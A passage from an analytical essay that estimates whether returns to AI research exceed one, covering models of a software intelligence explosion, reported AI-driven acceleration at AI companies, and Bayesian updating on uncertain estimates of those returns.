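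Research at the University of Chicago's XLab points the other way. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson reports that the algorithmic improvements that raise capabilities most at large scale are roughly the ones that take the most computing power to find and validate. This fits the retraining experiments by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in which most of the efficiency gain depended on scale.

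A company could avoid the problem for a while by making its present systems cheaper to run instead of building larger ones. Experiments at the present scale are enough for that, and the company could use the savings to run more copies. But this would produce more AI researchers of the same ability, and the other doubtful assumption behind the threshold is about how much those extra researchers are worth.

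Davidson estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance of a software intelligence explosion despite limits on computing power. He defines the explosion as at least a 100,000-fold gain in effective training computing power within a year, without new hardware. That is a far stricter condition than r > 1, so his figure does not estimate the probability that r exceeds one.

### More copies or more able systems

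In the Jones model, research input is a single number, and enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Ho and Whitfill raise the same objection for AI systems, since infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably change little.

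Tadepalli's alternative divides AI research into many tasks, all of them necessary. He defines capability as the share of tasks that AI systems can do, and only humans can do the rest. Efficiency is how much work a unit of computing power does on the tasks AI can do. These definitions differ from everyday usage. If a system writes better code than its predecessor at the same cost, and the predecessor could already do the job, that counts as a gain in efficiency. Capability rises only when AI takes over a task it could not do before.

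If only efficiency improves, the tasks still done by humans limit research capacity. Tadepalli sets σ, a measure of how easily output on one task can make up for a lack of output on another, at 0.61. With half the tasks automated, unlimited AI labour could then raise research capacity to no more than about six times what the human researchers could achieve alone. With 90 per cent automated, the limit would be about 370 times. Economists call this a Baumol effect, in which the slowest-improving part of a process comes to limit the whole.

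If only capability improves, the same computing power must be spread across more and more tasks. Total research capacity cannot exceed the human researchers plus the fixed number of AI researchers that the hardware can run, and a fixed workforce cannot overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

Sustained acceleration therefore requires both margins to improve fast enough relative to the growth of research input. For efficiency, the measure is the efficiency returns, the version of r that Tadepalli estimates at 1.07. For capability, it is the capability returns:

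capability returns = rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks / ((1−σ) × growth of research input)

Both returns have to exceed one, and the smaller of them determines how quickly progress speeds up or slows down.

Capability is harder to measure, because no public record shows which research tasks AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its own research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far each is automated, but has published only the totals. Tadepalli instead uses time horizons from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the system completes half the time. Since 2023 the horizon of the best systems has doubled about every 131 days, or grown by 1.93 log points a year. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of that growth to software and the rest to computing power.

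To convert longer horizons into a larger share of tasks automated, he needs to know how much research work consists of long tasks. He assumes that the share of work in tasks longer than a given length falls as a power of that length, and estimates the power at 1.31 from METR's test tasks. Each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60 per cent of the work that still required humans. The human share therefore shrinks by 1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93 = 1.16 log points a year. Dividing this by 0.39 (1 − σ) and by 0.86 for the growth of research staff gives capability returns of 3.45.

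The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22, and the median of Tadepalli's simulations is only 2.01. His central values for σ and for the power are both towards the favourable end of the ranges he considers. If σ were zero, so that tasks could not compensate for one another, capability returns would be about 1.35. If the power were 0.52, the bottom of its range, they would be about 1.37. Returns fall below one only when unfavourable values are combined, and with both of these they would be 0.54.

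The power of 1.31 has a particularly weak basis. Tadepalli fitted it to the 15 tasks that take humans more than four hours, the longest of which takes 18.5 hours. Including all tasks above one hour gives the 0.52. METR's tasks also have a clear scope and automatic scoring, which months-long research projects seldom have. If long projects make up more of AI research than the test tasks suggest, automation will proceed more slowly than he calculates.

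### The slower margin

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations that drew each input at random from its range.

| Outcome | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Efficiency and capability returns both above one | 49% |
| Only capability returns above one | 37% |
| Only efficiency returns above one | 7% |
| Neither above one | 7% |

The 49 per cent figure is the share of draws from ranges that Tadepalli chose to span the published evidence, and he warns that it is not the probability of a software intelligence explosion. Efficiency returns alone exceed one in 56 per cent of the draws. Requiring capability to keep up lowers that share by only seven percentage points, because efficiency returns are the lower of the two in 80 per cent of the draws.

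Learning only the true rate of efficiency progress would reduce the variance in whether a simulation meets both conditions by 45 per cent on average. Learning all five other inputs together would reduce it by 24 per cent, with the growth of research staff alone accounting for 11 percentage points. The rest of the variance comes from combinations of inputs. Almost none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress meet both conditions, compared with 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

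These percentages describe only the uncertainty inside Tadepalli's model, which includes the computing power that runs AI researchers but not the computing power they would need to test their ideas. He calls this experimental computing power one of the biggest potential bottlenecks and says that his paper is a theory of how AI labour could contribute to an explosion, not a full account of computing power. Including it could reverse the result. If the compute share is two thirds, efficiency returns would have to exceed three, and a rough calculation from his interval suggests that they do so in about one simulation in a hundred.

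His other omissions are less one-sided. His model would count an AI system that chose research directions better than any human only as an efficiency gain, although some forecasters expect such judgement to drive the whole explosion. The model also doesn't apply once AI does all the research, because its share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks but never reaches zero. After that point, the capability condition would no longer matter, only efficiency returns.

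### Capability as extra researchers

In the supplement to their paper, Chan and colleagues treat the same distinction more simply. They assume full automation and consider two extremes. In the first, which is the case behind the original threshold, all software progress reduces the compute needed to run AI systems. In the second, all software progress makes training more efficient, and companies use the gain to train more capable systems instead of running more copies. For the second case, Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers again grows in proportion to A, which they call potentially questionable. Both extremes give the condition r > 1.

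The assumption matters because it sets the threshold. Suppose that the effective number of researchers grows as A^m. The condition for acceleration becomes

m · r > 1

If each doubling of training efficiency is worth four times as many researchers, m is two and r has to exceed only 0.5. If it is worth only 1.4 times as many, m is a half and r has to exceed two. Chan and colleagues think m could be above one, because even very many mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. Tadepalli starts from almost the same observation but derives an additional condition that makes an explosion harder. They differ in their assumptions about automation. If AI can already do every task, greater ability helps further, but if it still can't do some tasks, that lack of ability holds back everything else.

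Nobody has measured m. Ho and Whitfill add that using intelligence as the measure of output would also change r, since intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency. A higher m could therefore come with a lower r, so the net effect is unclear.

Chan and colleagues treat limits on computing power separately from r. They calculate that progress could become ten times as fast within about 17 months, but they use Ho and Whitfill's uncorrected estimates and explicitly assume that no other bottleneck emerges. With a compute share of two thirds and the same values of λ and β, each doubling would take about 46 per cent longer than the last, instead of 24 per cent less time.

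### Which claims about r survive?

The corrections for limits on experiments and for tasks that only humans can do both make acceleration harder, so an r below one still implies that progress slows down. The chess estimate of 0.83 could support acceleration only if the effective number of researchers grew more than proportionally with capability, with m above about 1.2.

The claim that an r above one implies acceleration is much more fragile. It holds as stated if labour can easily replace computing power, or if experiments can stay small and the measured research input already includes the benefit of experiments that need less computing power. AI must also be able to do all the research, or be taking over the remaining tasks quickly enough. If instead σ is one and computing power has a fixed share, the threshold depends on that share. The table treats two published estimates as log-normal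 distributions and shows how much of each one's probability lies above each threshold.

| Compute share | r must exceed | Language models, from paper counts (median 1.89) | Tadepalli's efficiency returns (median 1.07) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 97% | 56% |
| One third | 1.5 | 76% | 22% |
| One half | 2 | 43% | 8% |
| Two thirds | 3 | 8% | 1% |

The right-hand column is still too favourable below its first row, because Tadepalli divides by staff growth alone. Estimates close to one, such as his 1.07 and the 0.96 for OpenAI, fall short of the threshold if compute has even a small share. The 1.89 meets it only if compute's share is at most 47 per cent, and Ho and Whitfill's lowest figure for OpenAI is 59 per cent.

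The claim that automation would bring a burst of faster progress is the most robust, because it does not depend on r. A fixed supply of chips makes the burst smaller. With a compute share of two thirds and a λ of one, a million times as many researchers would make progress a hundred times as fast. If σ is 0.83, the same increase would make progress less than eight times as fast.

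## Can the present pace of AI progress tell us whether returns exceed one?

Progress at some leading AI companies seems to have sped up since late 2025, probably in part because of their own AI systems. This alone is weak evidence about r, because with λ at one, a 20 per cent rise in research input at first makes progress 20 per cent faster whether r is 0.6 or 1.2. The growth rates differ only as the easier improvements run out. If research input then stays fixed, doubling software efficiency cuts the growth rate to about 31 per cent of its former level with r at 0.6, and to about 56 per cent with r at 1.2.

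If efficiency triples every year, as Ho and Whitfill assume, it doubles every seven to eight months. A year of data could therefore separate high from low returns if research input stayed fixed. But companies keep hiring, buying chips and improving their AI tools. A laboratory with an r of 0.6 can keep up a fast pace if its input grows quickly enough, and one with an r of 1.2 slows down if its input stalls. To infer r from an acceleration, we need to know how much research input grew as well as how much progress sped up.

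A lack of acceleration is not conclusive either. In the model from *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a feedback loop can become self-amplifying before progress visibly accelerates.

### How strong is the feedback loop?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper that nine economists published in September 2026, estimates the strength of the whole loop instead of r alone. It multiplies three quantities:

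r × (rise in research effort per point of capability) × (points of capability per log point of efficiency)

Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product exceeds one. The paper measures capability on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI), where one log point of efficiency corresponds to about 6.5 points. It assumes that staff and computing power for experiments both triple each year, as efficiency does, so r is one. The product then exceeds one if each extra ECI point raises research effort by more than about 15 per cent.

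To test this, the economists compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from around the time of the earlier release did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, which makes the product about 0.56. The economists conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

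This calculation assumes that r equals one, so it cannot test whether r exceeds one. With Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.89, from counts of language-model papers, the product would be 1.06. The fourfold figure, however, probably makes the product too high. The paper calls it very likely an overestimate and adds that labour is only one part of research. If labour has a weight of one third, a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort only 1.6-fold, and the product, with r still equal to one, is 0.19. In a note for METR (2026), two of the same researchers describe the calibration as very loose and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

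The assumed r could also be too high for the present because it leaves out the computing power that AI agents use for research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, or at least 9.2 log points a year. If these agents made up even 5 per cent of research spending, research input would be growing at about 1.5 log points a year instead of 1.1. Unless efficiency growth had also sped up, r would then be about 0.73. A chart that Willison (2026) reproduces from an OpenAI report shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Over 250 working days, that would add $150,000 a year in research costs that staff counts don't include.

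The futurist Ramez Naam argued in September that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The economists' method gives a similar figure when labour has a weight of one third, since 0.19 would have to rise about fivefold to reach one. Much of Naam's evidence concerns how little research AI can do alone. Without human help, OpenAI's models succeeded at 86 per cent of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Their success rate was 80 per cent on tasks of about 15 minutes, and their results in July were no better than those for January to July as a whole. Benchmark scores would suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's models from that period, could succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about four hours.

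Naam acknowledges that the two sets of tasks are not directly comparable. Both measure which tasks AI can do unaided, not how quickly improvements get harder to find. They also don't establish how much AI adds to research input, because a model that can only do short tasks unaided may still save a researcher most of a day on a longer task if it needs just one correction halfway through.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas come closer to measuring β. According to Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, they find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress takes more research spending than the last. They also estimate a model of the feedback loop and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes a positive β more likely, but a positive β is compatible with returns above or below one. With λ at one, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.8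 times as much effort as the one before if r is 1.2, and 3.2 times as much if r is 0.6. Returns exceed one only if this factor is below two, so the size of the increase matters more than the fact that costs are rising. Spending is also an imperfect measure of effort, because computing power gets cheaper while researchers' pay rises.

### Anthropic's faster year

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most direct measurement of an acceleration. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's test scores for released and unreleased models, its training computation, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

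METR measured the pace of progress on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's main result, that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

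The estimate depends heavily on which data are used. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 for different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Many of the tests have clear right answers, so the acceleration may be smaller on research that is harder to judge. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, traces the estimate through three documents. Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, a later card for a Haiku model put it at about 1.7, and METR's figure of 1.9 included further unreleased models. The rise from 1.7 to 1.9 therefore reflects new data points and doesn't show that progress sped up between the two documents.

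Anthropic's policy sets a threshold that is met when AI doubles the pace of progress. In August the company said its models had not reached it. METR thinks it plausible that the models of 15 July already had, according to its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) reports that by early November Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded to METR's report in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research, says it is hard to tell by exactly how much, and promises a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

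The 80 per cent figure matters more for r than the 1.9 figure and is much harder to check. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes part of the argument. A wave of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but none explains why it has lasted.

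This reasoning fits the Jones model, in which a single discovery raises the level of A and makes later progress harder. But some discoveries open a new area with many easy gains, which can keep progress fast for years. The wider acceleration that Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models may be an example. METR has seen internal evidence that may rule out something similar at Anthropic, but outsiders can't verify its judgement.

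### How much has AI added to research input?

According to The Indian Express, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model reported in informal polls and interviews that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, gets a similar number by working backwards from the pace of progress. Better software and more training computation both raise capability. Growth in computation did not speed up, so software progress must have become 2 to 3 times as fast for the overall pace to double. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, doubling labour alone makes software progress only 1.4 times as fast, so this speedup would require a four- to ninefold boost to researchers' labour. She raises this to perhaps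 tenfold because improvements became harder to find during the faster period, and she stresses that the figure is very uncertain.

Her estimate and the staff's self-reports support each other only if labour and computing power matter equally. With a compute share of two thirds, the boost to labour would have to be 8- to 27-fold, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

Self-reports of productivity have a poor record. A controlled trial in early 2025 found that experienced open-source developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI (METR, 2026). With later tools, returning developers finished tasks 18 per cent faster and new recruits 4 per cent faster, though both intervals include no effect. The real gain could be much larger, because some developers stayed out of the experiment and some tasks were withheld from it. In a separate survey, technical workers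 put the benefit at 1.4 to 2 times (METR, 2026). Neither the developers nor the survey respondents had Anthropic's unreleased models.

Counts of code give a figure in between. Anthropic says its engineers each merged about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. METR (2026) calculates that if coding used to take half of a researcher's time, this increase multiplies output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. The gain is between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI mostly speeds up less important code, and lower still if AI writes longer programs to do the same job.

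Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures the share of work that AI does. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes six levels, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person oversees it. Claude reached that level on 26 per cent of the company's AI R&D work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February, and had full autonomy on none of it. In Tadepalli's model of research as a set of necessary tasks, automating 26 per cent of them could raise research capacity at most about 2.2-fold, even with unlimited AI labour. For the 12-fold self-reports to be accurate, there would have to be large gains on the other tasks too. That is possible, since AI at least collaborates on more than 90 per cent of the work.

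### Estimating r from the acceleration

The pace and the growth of research input together imply a value of r. Suppose software progress jumps to m times its old rate and stays there for a year. With λ at one, the Jones equation gives

r = m · g_A / ln(N / m)

where g_A is the old rate in log points a year and N is the factor by which research input grew over the year. Part of the growth in input, a factor of m, goes into raising the pace. The rest offsets the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

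This rough calculation uses Ho and Whitfill's g_A of 1.1 and software progress 2.5 times as fast, the middle of Cotra's range. It uses OpenAI's growth in staff and computing power in place of Anthropic's. The table multiplies that growth by the boost from AI, after reducing the boost to allow for labour's share of research. The last column uses METR's lower estimate of the acceleration, 1.4, which makes software progress about 1.6 times as fast.

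| Compute share | r must exceed | r if AI boosts labour 12-fold and capability grows twice as fast | r if AI boosts labour sixfold and capability grows twice as fast | r if AI boosts labour 12-fold and capability grows 1.4 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| One half | 2 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Two thirds | 3 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 1.2 |

With the reported figures, r is close to the threshold that each compute share implies. In every row, r is above the threshold if staff overstate their gains by a factor of two, and below it if 1.4 is the better measure of the acceleration. Anthropic's progress over the year is therefore compatible with both high and low returns, and the answer depends on an informal poll and on which companies' models the trend line includes.

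The implied r is higher when AI helps less, because if a small increase in research effort produced the whole acceleration, improvements cannot have been getting much harder to find. Sceptics who doubt the 12-fold figure but accept the doubled pace must therefore accept a higher r, unless something besides research effort sped up progress. The sixfold column also applies if the 12-fold boost is real but AI had already doubled productivity by October 2025, because the formula depends on how much research input grew during the year.

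Uncertainty about λ weakens the estimate just as much. If λ is a half, so that extra labour partly duplicates existing work, the 1.1 in the first row becomes 1.8. We cannot separate λ from β using one year with one change of pace, for the same reason that we could not using the smooth US productivity series.

Two errors probably make the table's values too high. First, if AI caused only 80 per cent of the acceleration, research input need not explain all of the faster pace. Second, AECI, like other capability scales, also measures new abilities, so it may overstate the efficiency gains that matter for the loop.

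A third possibility is that the acceleration is real but temporary. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low branches. Thousands of agents might quickly find many small optimisations that researchers never had time for, after which the remaining improvements would still depend on people. Applying the formula during this period would give a high r, even though the agents could not sustain the pace.

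### Evidence that would separate high from low returns

A second year of similar measurements would be much more informative than the first. For software progress to stay at 2.5 times its old pace for another year, research input would have to grow about 98-fold if r is 0.6 and about tenfold if r is 1.2. Even crude measures of input could be enough to distinguish the two cases. If input grew only tenfold and r were 0.6, the pace would fall well below its present level within the year.

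Companies already have much of the necessary data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* recommends that they publish the growth of their software efficiency, the computing power used for models released since 2024, and how they divide their research budgets between people, experiments and running AI agents. No public figure exists for the last of these. The paper also recommends publishing staff counts that separate researchers from other employees, which would reduce one of the larger uncertainties in existing estimates of r.

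Small public projects could supply the long record of effort that AI research lacks. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements have made training 33 times as fast. It also reports METR's estimate that each 1 per cent of speed-up took about 16 hours of human work on average, based on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates. That average alone does not determine r. With λ at one, the last 1 per cent would have taken about 340 times as much work as the first if r is 0.6, and about 18 times as much if r is 1.2. With a log of the hours spent on each improvement, we could tell which value is closer, at least for small models.

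An experiment could test the same thing without waiting for more historical data. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a recent speedrun record, and they made only small gains. The same models could also start from a much older record with the same budget. If the newer program is four times as efficient as the older one, progress from the newer program should be about 10 per cent as fast as progress from the older one when r is 0.6, and 31 per cent as fast when r is 1.2. The main difficulty is that the models' training data may include the later improvements, which would make progress from the older record too easy and the estimate of r too low.

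Allocating computing budgets at random, as Ho and Whitfill propose, would address a different uncertainty. If teams with four times the computing power made twice as much progress, each 1 per cent of extra computing power would produce about 0.5 per cent more progress. Varying the amount of labour as well would show how easily researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. These results would help estimate λ and the threshold that r has to pass. They would not reveal β unless the experiment lasted long enough for the easier improvements to run out.

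Such a trial is expensive, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests cheaper versions. Companies could vary the number of AI agents instead of the number of people. They could also ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The answers would be opinions, though, and might be no more reliable than the productivity surveys.

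Ho and Whitfill also want to test how well methods that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. The more reliably they do, the smaller experiments can be and the closer the threshold stays to one. A dedicated test at full size would be very expensive, but companies already test new methods on small models before adopting them. They could record the predicted gain each time and compare it with the actual gain at full size.

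## How is a prior updated when the evidence is weak?

The existing estimates of r are too imprecise to settle on their own whether it exceeds one. What someone should conclude from them depends partly on how probable they thought it was beforehand. Bayes' rule combines the two. Its simplest form uses odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

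odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a measurement is three times as probable if r exceeds one as it is if r does not. Someone who started with a probability of 5 per cent, or odds of 1 to 19, multiplies those odds by three to get 3 to 19, a probability of about 14 per cent.

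The difficulty in applying this to r is that "r exceeds one" includes both 1.01 and 5. A measured value of 1.07 is quite probable if the true r is 1.1 and very improbable if it is 5. To say how probable the measurement is "if r exceeds one", we first need to know how probable each value above one was. For a quantity that can take many values, Bayes' rule therefore works on each value separately:

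posterior probability of a value ∝ prior probability of that value × likelihood of the evidence under that value

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing each value's product of prior and likelihood by the total of these products makes the probabilities add up to one. The probability that r exceeds one is then the sum of the probabilities of all values above one. If the prior and likelihood are normal distributions, a pocket calculator is enough to work this out. In Erdil and colleagues' model, the total is too hard to calculate, so they used a program that samples combinations of parameters in proportion to their posterior probability.

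### Why the calculation uses ln r

The natural logarithm of r suits a normal distribution better than r itself. A normal distribution extends to negative numbers, but r is positive in any field where progress gets harder, while ln r can be any number. The logarithm of one is zero, so r exceeds one exactly when ln r is positive.

Errors in r also tend to be multiplicative, because most estimates are ratios of two growth rates. On a natural-log scale, an estimate that is half the true value and one that is double it are equally far off, by 0.69. Tadepalli's 95 per cent interval for r, from 0.45 to 2.52, is nearly symmetric on this scale, because each end is a factor of about 2.4 from the central estimate of 1.07.

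Suppose the prior for ln r is normal with mean m₀ and standard deviation s₀, and a study estimates ln r at x with standard error s. Statisticians call one divided by the square of a standard deviation the precision. The posterior is also normal, and its precision is the sum of the other two:

posterior precision = 1/s₀² + 1/s²

posterior mean = (m₀/s₀² + x/s²) / (1/s₀² + 1/s²)

The posterior mean is an average of the prior mean and the estimate, weighted by their precisions. The posterior standard deviation is one divided by the square root of the posterior precision. Then

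probability that r exceeds one = Φ(posterior mean / posterior standard deviation)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Φ(0) is 50 per cent and Φ(−1) is about 16 per cent.

### A worked example

These numbers illustrate the method and are not a recommended answer. The prior has a median of 0.32, the figure for the US economy, and a standard deviation of 0.7 in ln r. Under this prior, r has a 95 per cent chance of lying between 0.08 and 1.26, and a 5 per cent chance of exceeding one. The evidence is Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 from recent AI progress. Its 95 per cent interval runs from −0.80 to 0.92 in logarithms. That width of 1.72 equals 3.92 standard errors, so the standard error is 0.44.

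| | Median r | Mean of ln r | Standard deviation | Precision | Probability that r exceeds one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.32 | −1.14 | 0.70 | 2.04 | 5% |
| Estimate | 1.07 | 0.07 | 0.44 | 5.17 | |
| Posterior | 0.76 | −0.27 | 0.37 | 7.21 | 23% |

The posterior mean is (2.04 × −1.14 + 5.17 × 0.07) / 7.21, or −0.27, so the probability that the returns exceed one is Φ(−0.27/0.37), or 23 per cent. The estimate has 72 per cent of the total precision, so the median moves 72 per cent of the way from 0.32 to 1.07 on the logarithmic scale but remains below one.

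The odds that r exceeds one rise from about 1 in 18 to about 3 in 10, a factor of 5.5. The measured value of 1.07 hardly distinguishes an r of 0.95 from an r of 1.05, but it counts heavily against the low values that the prior favoured. It is about 32 times as probable if r is 1.5 as if r is 0.32. The odds rise because probability shifts upwards from values like 0.32, some of it past one.

Most of the 23 per cent lies fairly close to the threshold. About 7 percentage points are between 1 and 1.1, and only about 3 are above 1.5. Values just above one can matter a lot for timing, as *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows. It models AI progress as a series of improvements that arrive at random, and more often as software gets better. In this model, progress eventually explodes whenever r exceeds one, but takes longer to do so the closer r is to one. If r might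 be arbitrarily close to the threshold, the average wait is infinite, even among only the cases where r exceeds one.

### Allowing for structural error

Nearly all of the standard error of 0.44 in r comes from uncertainty about two growth rates. In Tadepalli's simulations, efficiency growth has a standard deviation of 0.40 in logarithms, and staff growth ranges from 0.64 to 1.15 log points a year. The standard error barely accounts for the possibility that prices are a poor guide to efficiency, or that staff numbers are the wrong measure of research input.

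A simple way to allow for such structural error is to treat it as a second, independent source of error and add the squares:

total standard error² = study's standard error² + structural error²

The size of the structural error is a matter of judgement. One possible guide is the spread of Erdil and colleagues' five estimates for software, which typically differ from their average by a factor of 1.7. The table shows the worked example with an error of that size, and with one large enough to double the standard error.

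| Typical structural error | Total standard error | Weight on the estimate | Posterior median | Probability that r exceeds one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 72% | 0.76 | 23% |
| A factor of 1.7 | 0.69 | 51% | 0.59 | 14% |
| A factor of 2.1 | 0.88 | 39% | 0.51 | 11% |

Doubling the standard error roughly halves the probability that r exceeds one, even though the central estimate is unchanged. The effect is larger for estimates that look more decisive. With the same prior, Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.89 for language models would give a probability of 85 per cent if its published interval captured all the uncertainty, but 33 per cent if the true standard error were twice as large.

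When there is reason to think an estimate errs in a particular direction, we should subtract the expected error before updating and include uncertainty about its size in the standard error. If research input should include computing power for experiments, Tadepalli's rate of efficiency growth implies an r of about 0.80 instead of 1.07. If research input should include slower-growing research outside the leading companies, r could be about 1.7. With a standard error of 0.88, the first correction lowers the probability in the worked example from 11 to 8 per cent, and the second raises it to 18 per cent.

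More studies of the same kind do little to reduce structural error. Suppose four studies each had a standard error of 0.44, but all of them counted staff in the same flawed way. Averaging them would halve the error from chance to 0.22. But if the flaw added an error of a factor of 2.1, the total standard error would fall only from 0.88 to 0.79. A single study with a different measure of effort might be more informative than several that share the same measure.

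### Why a share of simulations is not a probability

In 56 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations, r exceeds one. The simulations use no information about returns in other technologies, so a draw with an r of 2 counts as much as a draw with an r of 0.5.

The share of simulations equals a posterior probability only if the prior on ln r is flat. In the normal formulas, the prior's precision falls towards zero as its standard deviation grows, until the posterior depends only on the estimate. The probability that r exceeds one is then Φ(0.07/0.44), or 56 per cent. A flat prior makes every doubling of r equally probable before the evidence, so an r between 1,000 and 2,000 would have to be as probable as an r between 1 and 2.

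Someone with the prior from the worked example would give the draws different weights. An r of 0.5 is about 25 times as probable under that prior as an r of 2, so a draw of 0.5 should count about 25 times as much. Weighting all the draws this way lowers the 56 per cent to about 23 per cent. Tadepalli's warning against reading his 49 per cent as a probability also applies to the 56 per cent.

Several flat priors could be said to represent ignorance, but they give different probabilities that r exceeds one, because a prior that is flat in one quantity is not flat in another. With Tadepalli's estimate, a prior flat in ln r gives 56 per cent. A prior flat in r gives 72 per cent, because it makes the interval from 1 to 2 twice as probable as the interval from 0.5 to 1. With λ set to one, r is 1/β, and a prior flat in β gives 39 per cent.

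A method for calculating 95 per cent confidence intervals is sound if, over many studies, 95 per cent of its intervals contain the true value. Many readers take this to mean that any one interval has a 95 per cent chance of containing it. In *A default prior for regression coefficients*, van Zwet (2018) points out that this reading, too, is valid only under a flat prior. He calls the flat prior "very informative" about both the size and the sign of an effect, and says that it exaggerates the evidence about the sign. This matters here because asking whether r exceeds one is the same as asking whether ln r is positive.

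Li and colleagues make the assumption openly. They take a 90 per cent interval for r from 0.727 to 2.094, which matches Ho and Whitfill's interval for computer vision, and turn it into a log-normal distribution that gives a 74 per cent probability that r exceeds one. They say this does not validate the distribution as a prior. Treating the interval as evidence instead, and combining it with the prior from the worked example, gives a probability of 47 per cent.

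People can do the same thing without calculating a probability. Chan and colleagues conclude that central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 suggest radical acceleration after full automation, though they note that the uncertainty is substantial. Taking central estimates at face value gives no weight to the lower returns in most other fields. Someone who thinks returns in those fields are irrelevant to AI may be right to do this, but they need to argue for that view.

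### How much an estimate near one can show

An estimate just above one does not by itself make it more likely than not that r exceeds one. If the prior had a median of one and the same standard deviation of 0.7, the odds would start even, and Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 would raise the probability only to 55 per cent. With the prior median at 0.32, an estimate would have to be about 1.57 to make the odds even if the standard error stayed at 0.44, or about 6 if the standard error were 0.88.

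Weak evidence moves a firm prior very little. Suppose the prior has the same median of 0.32 but half the standard deviation, 0.35, and the estimate of 1.07 has twice the standard error, 0.88. The estimate then raises the median only to 0.38, and the probability that r exceeds one stays below 1 per cent. Precise evidence moves a prior much further. If the estimate of 1.07 had a standard error of 0.1, the original prior would yield a probability of 67 per cent, close to the 75 per cent from a flat prior.

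A result can raise the probability that r exceeds one without being statistically significant. An estimate is significantly above one if an estimate at least that high would be rare when the true r is one. When a study is too imprecise to pass this test, not passing is not evidence that r is below one. Ho and Whitfill's estimate for computer vision is 1.26, and its interval includes one, so it is not significantly above one. But an estimate of 1.26 is about six times as probable if r is 1.5 as if r is 0.67, which is equally far from one on a logarithmic scale. This result should therefore raise the probability that r exceeds one for someone who starts at even odds.

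Erdil and colleagues note that their chess estimate of 0.83 is not significantly below one. If a lack of significance for computer vision were evidence of low returns, the lack of significance for chess would have to be evidence of high returns, even though the estimate is below one. In both cases, the estimate and its standard error are more informative than whether the result is statistically significant.

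### Shrinkage

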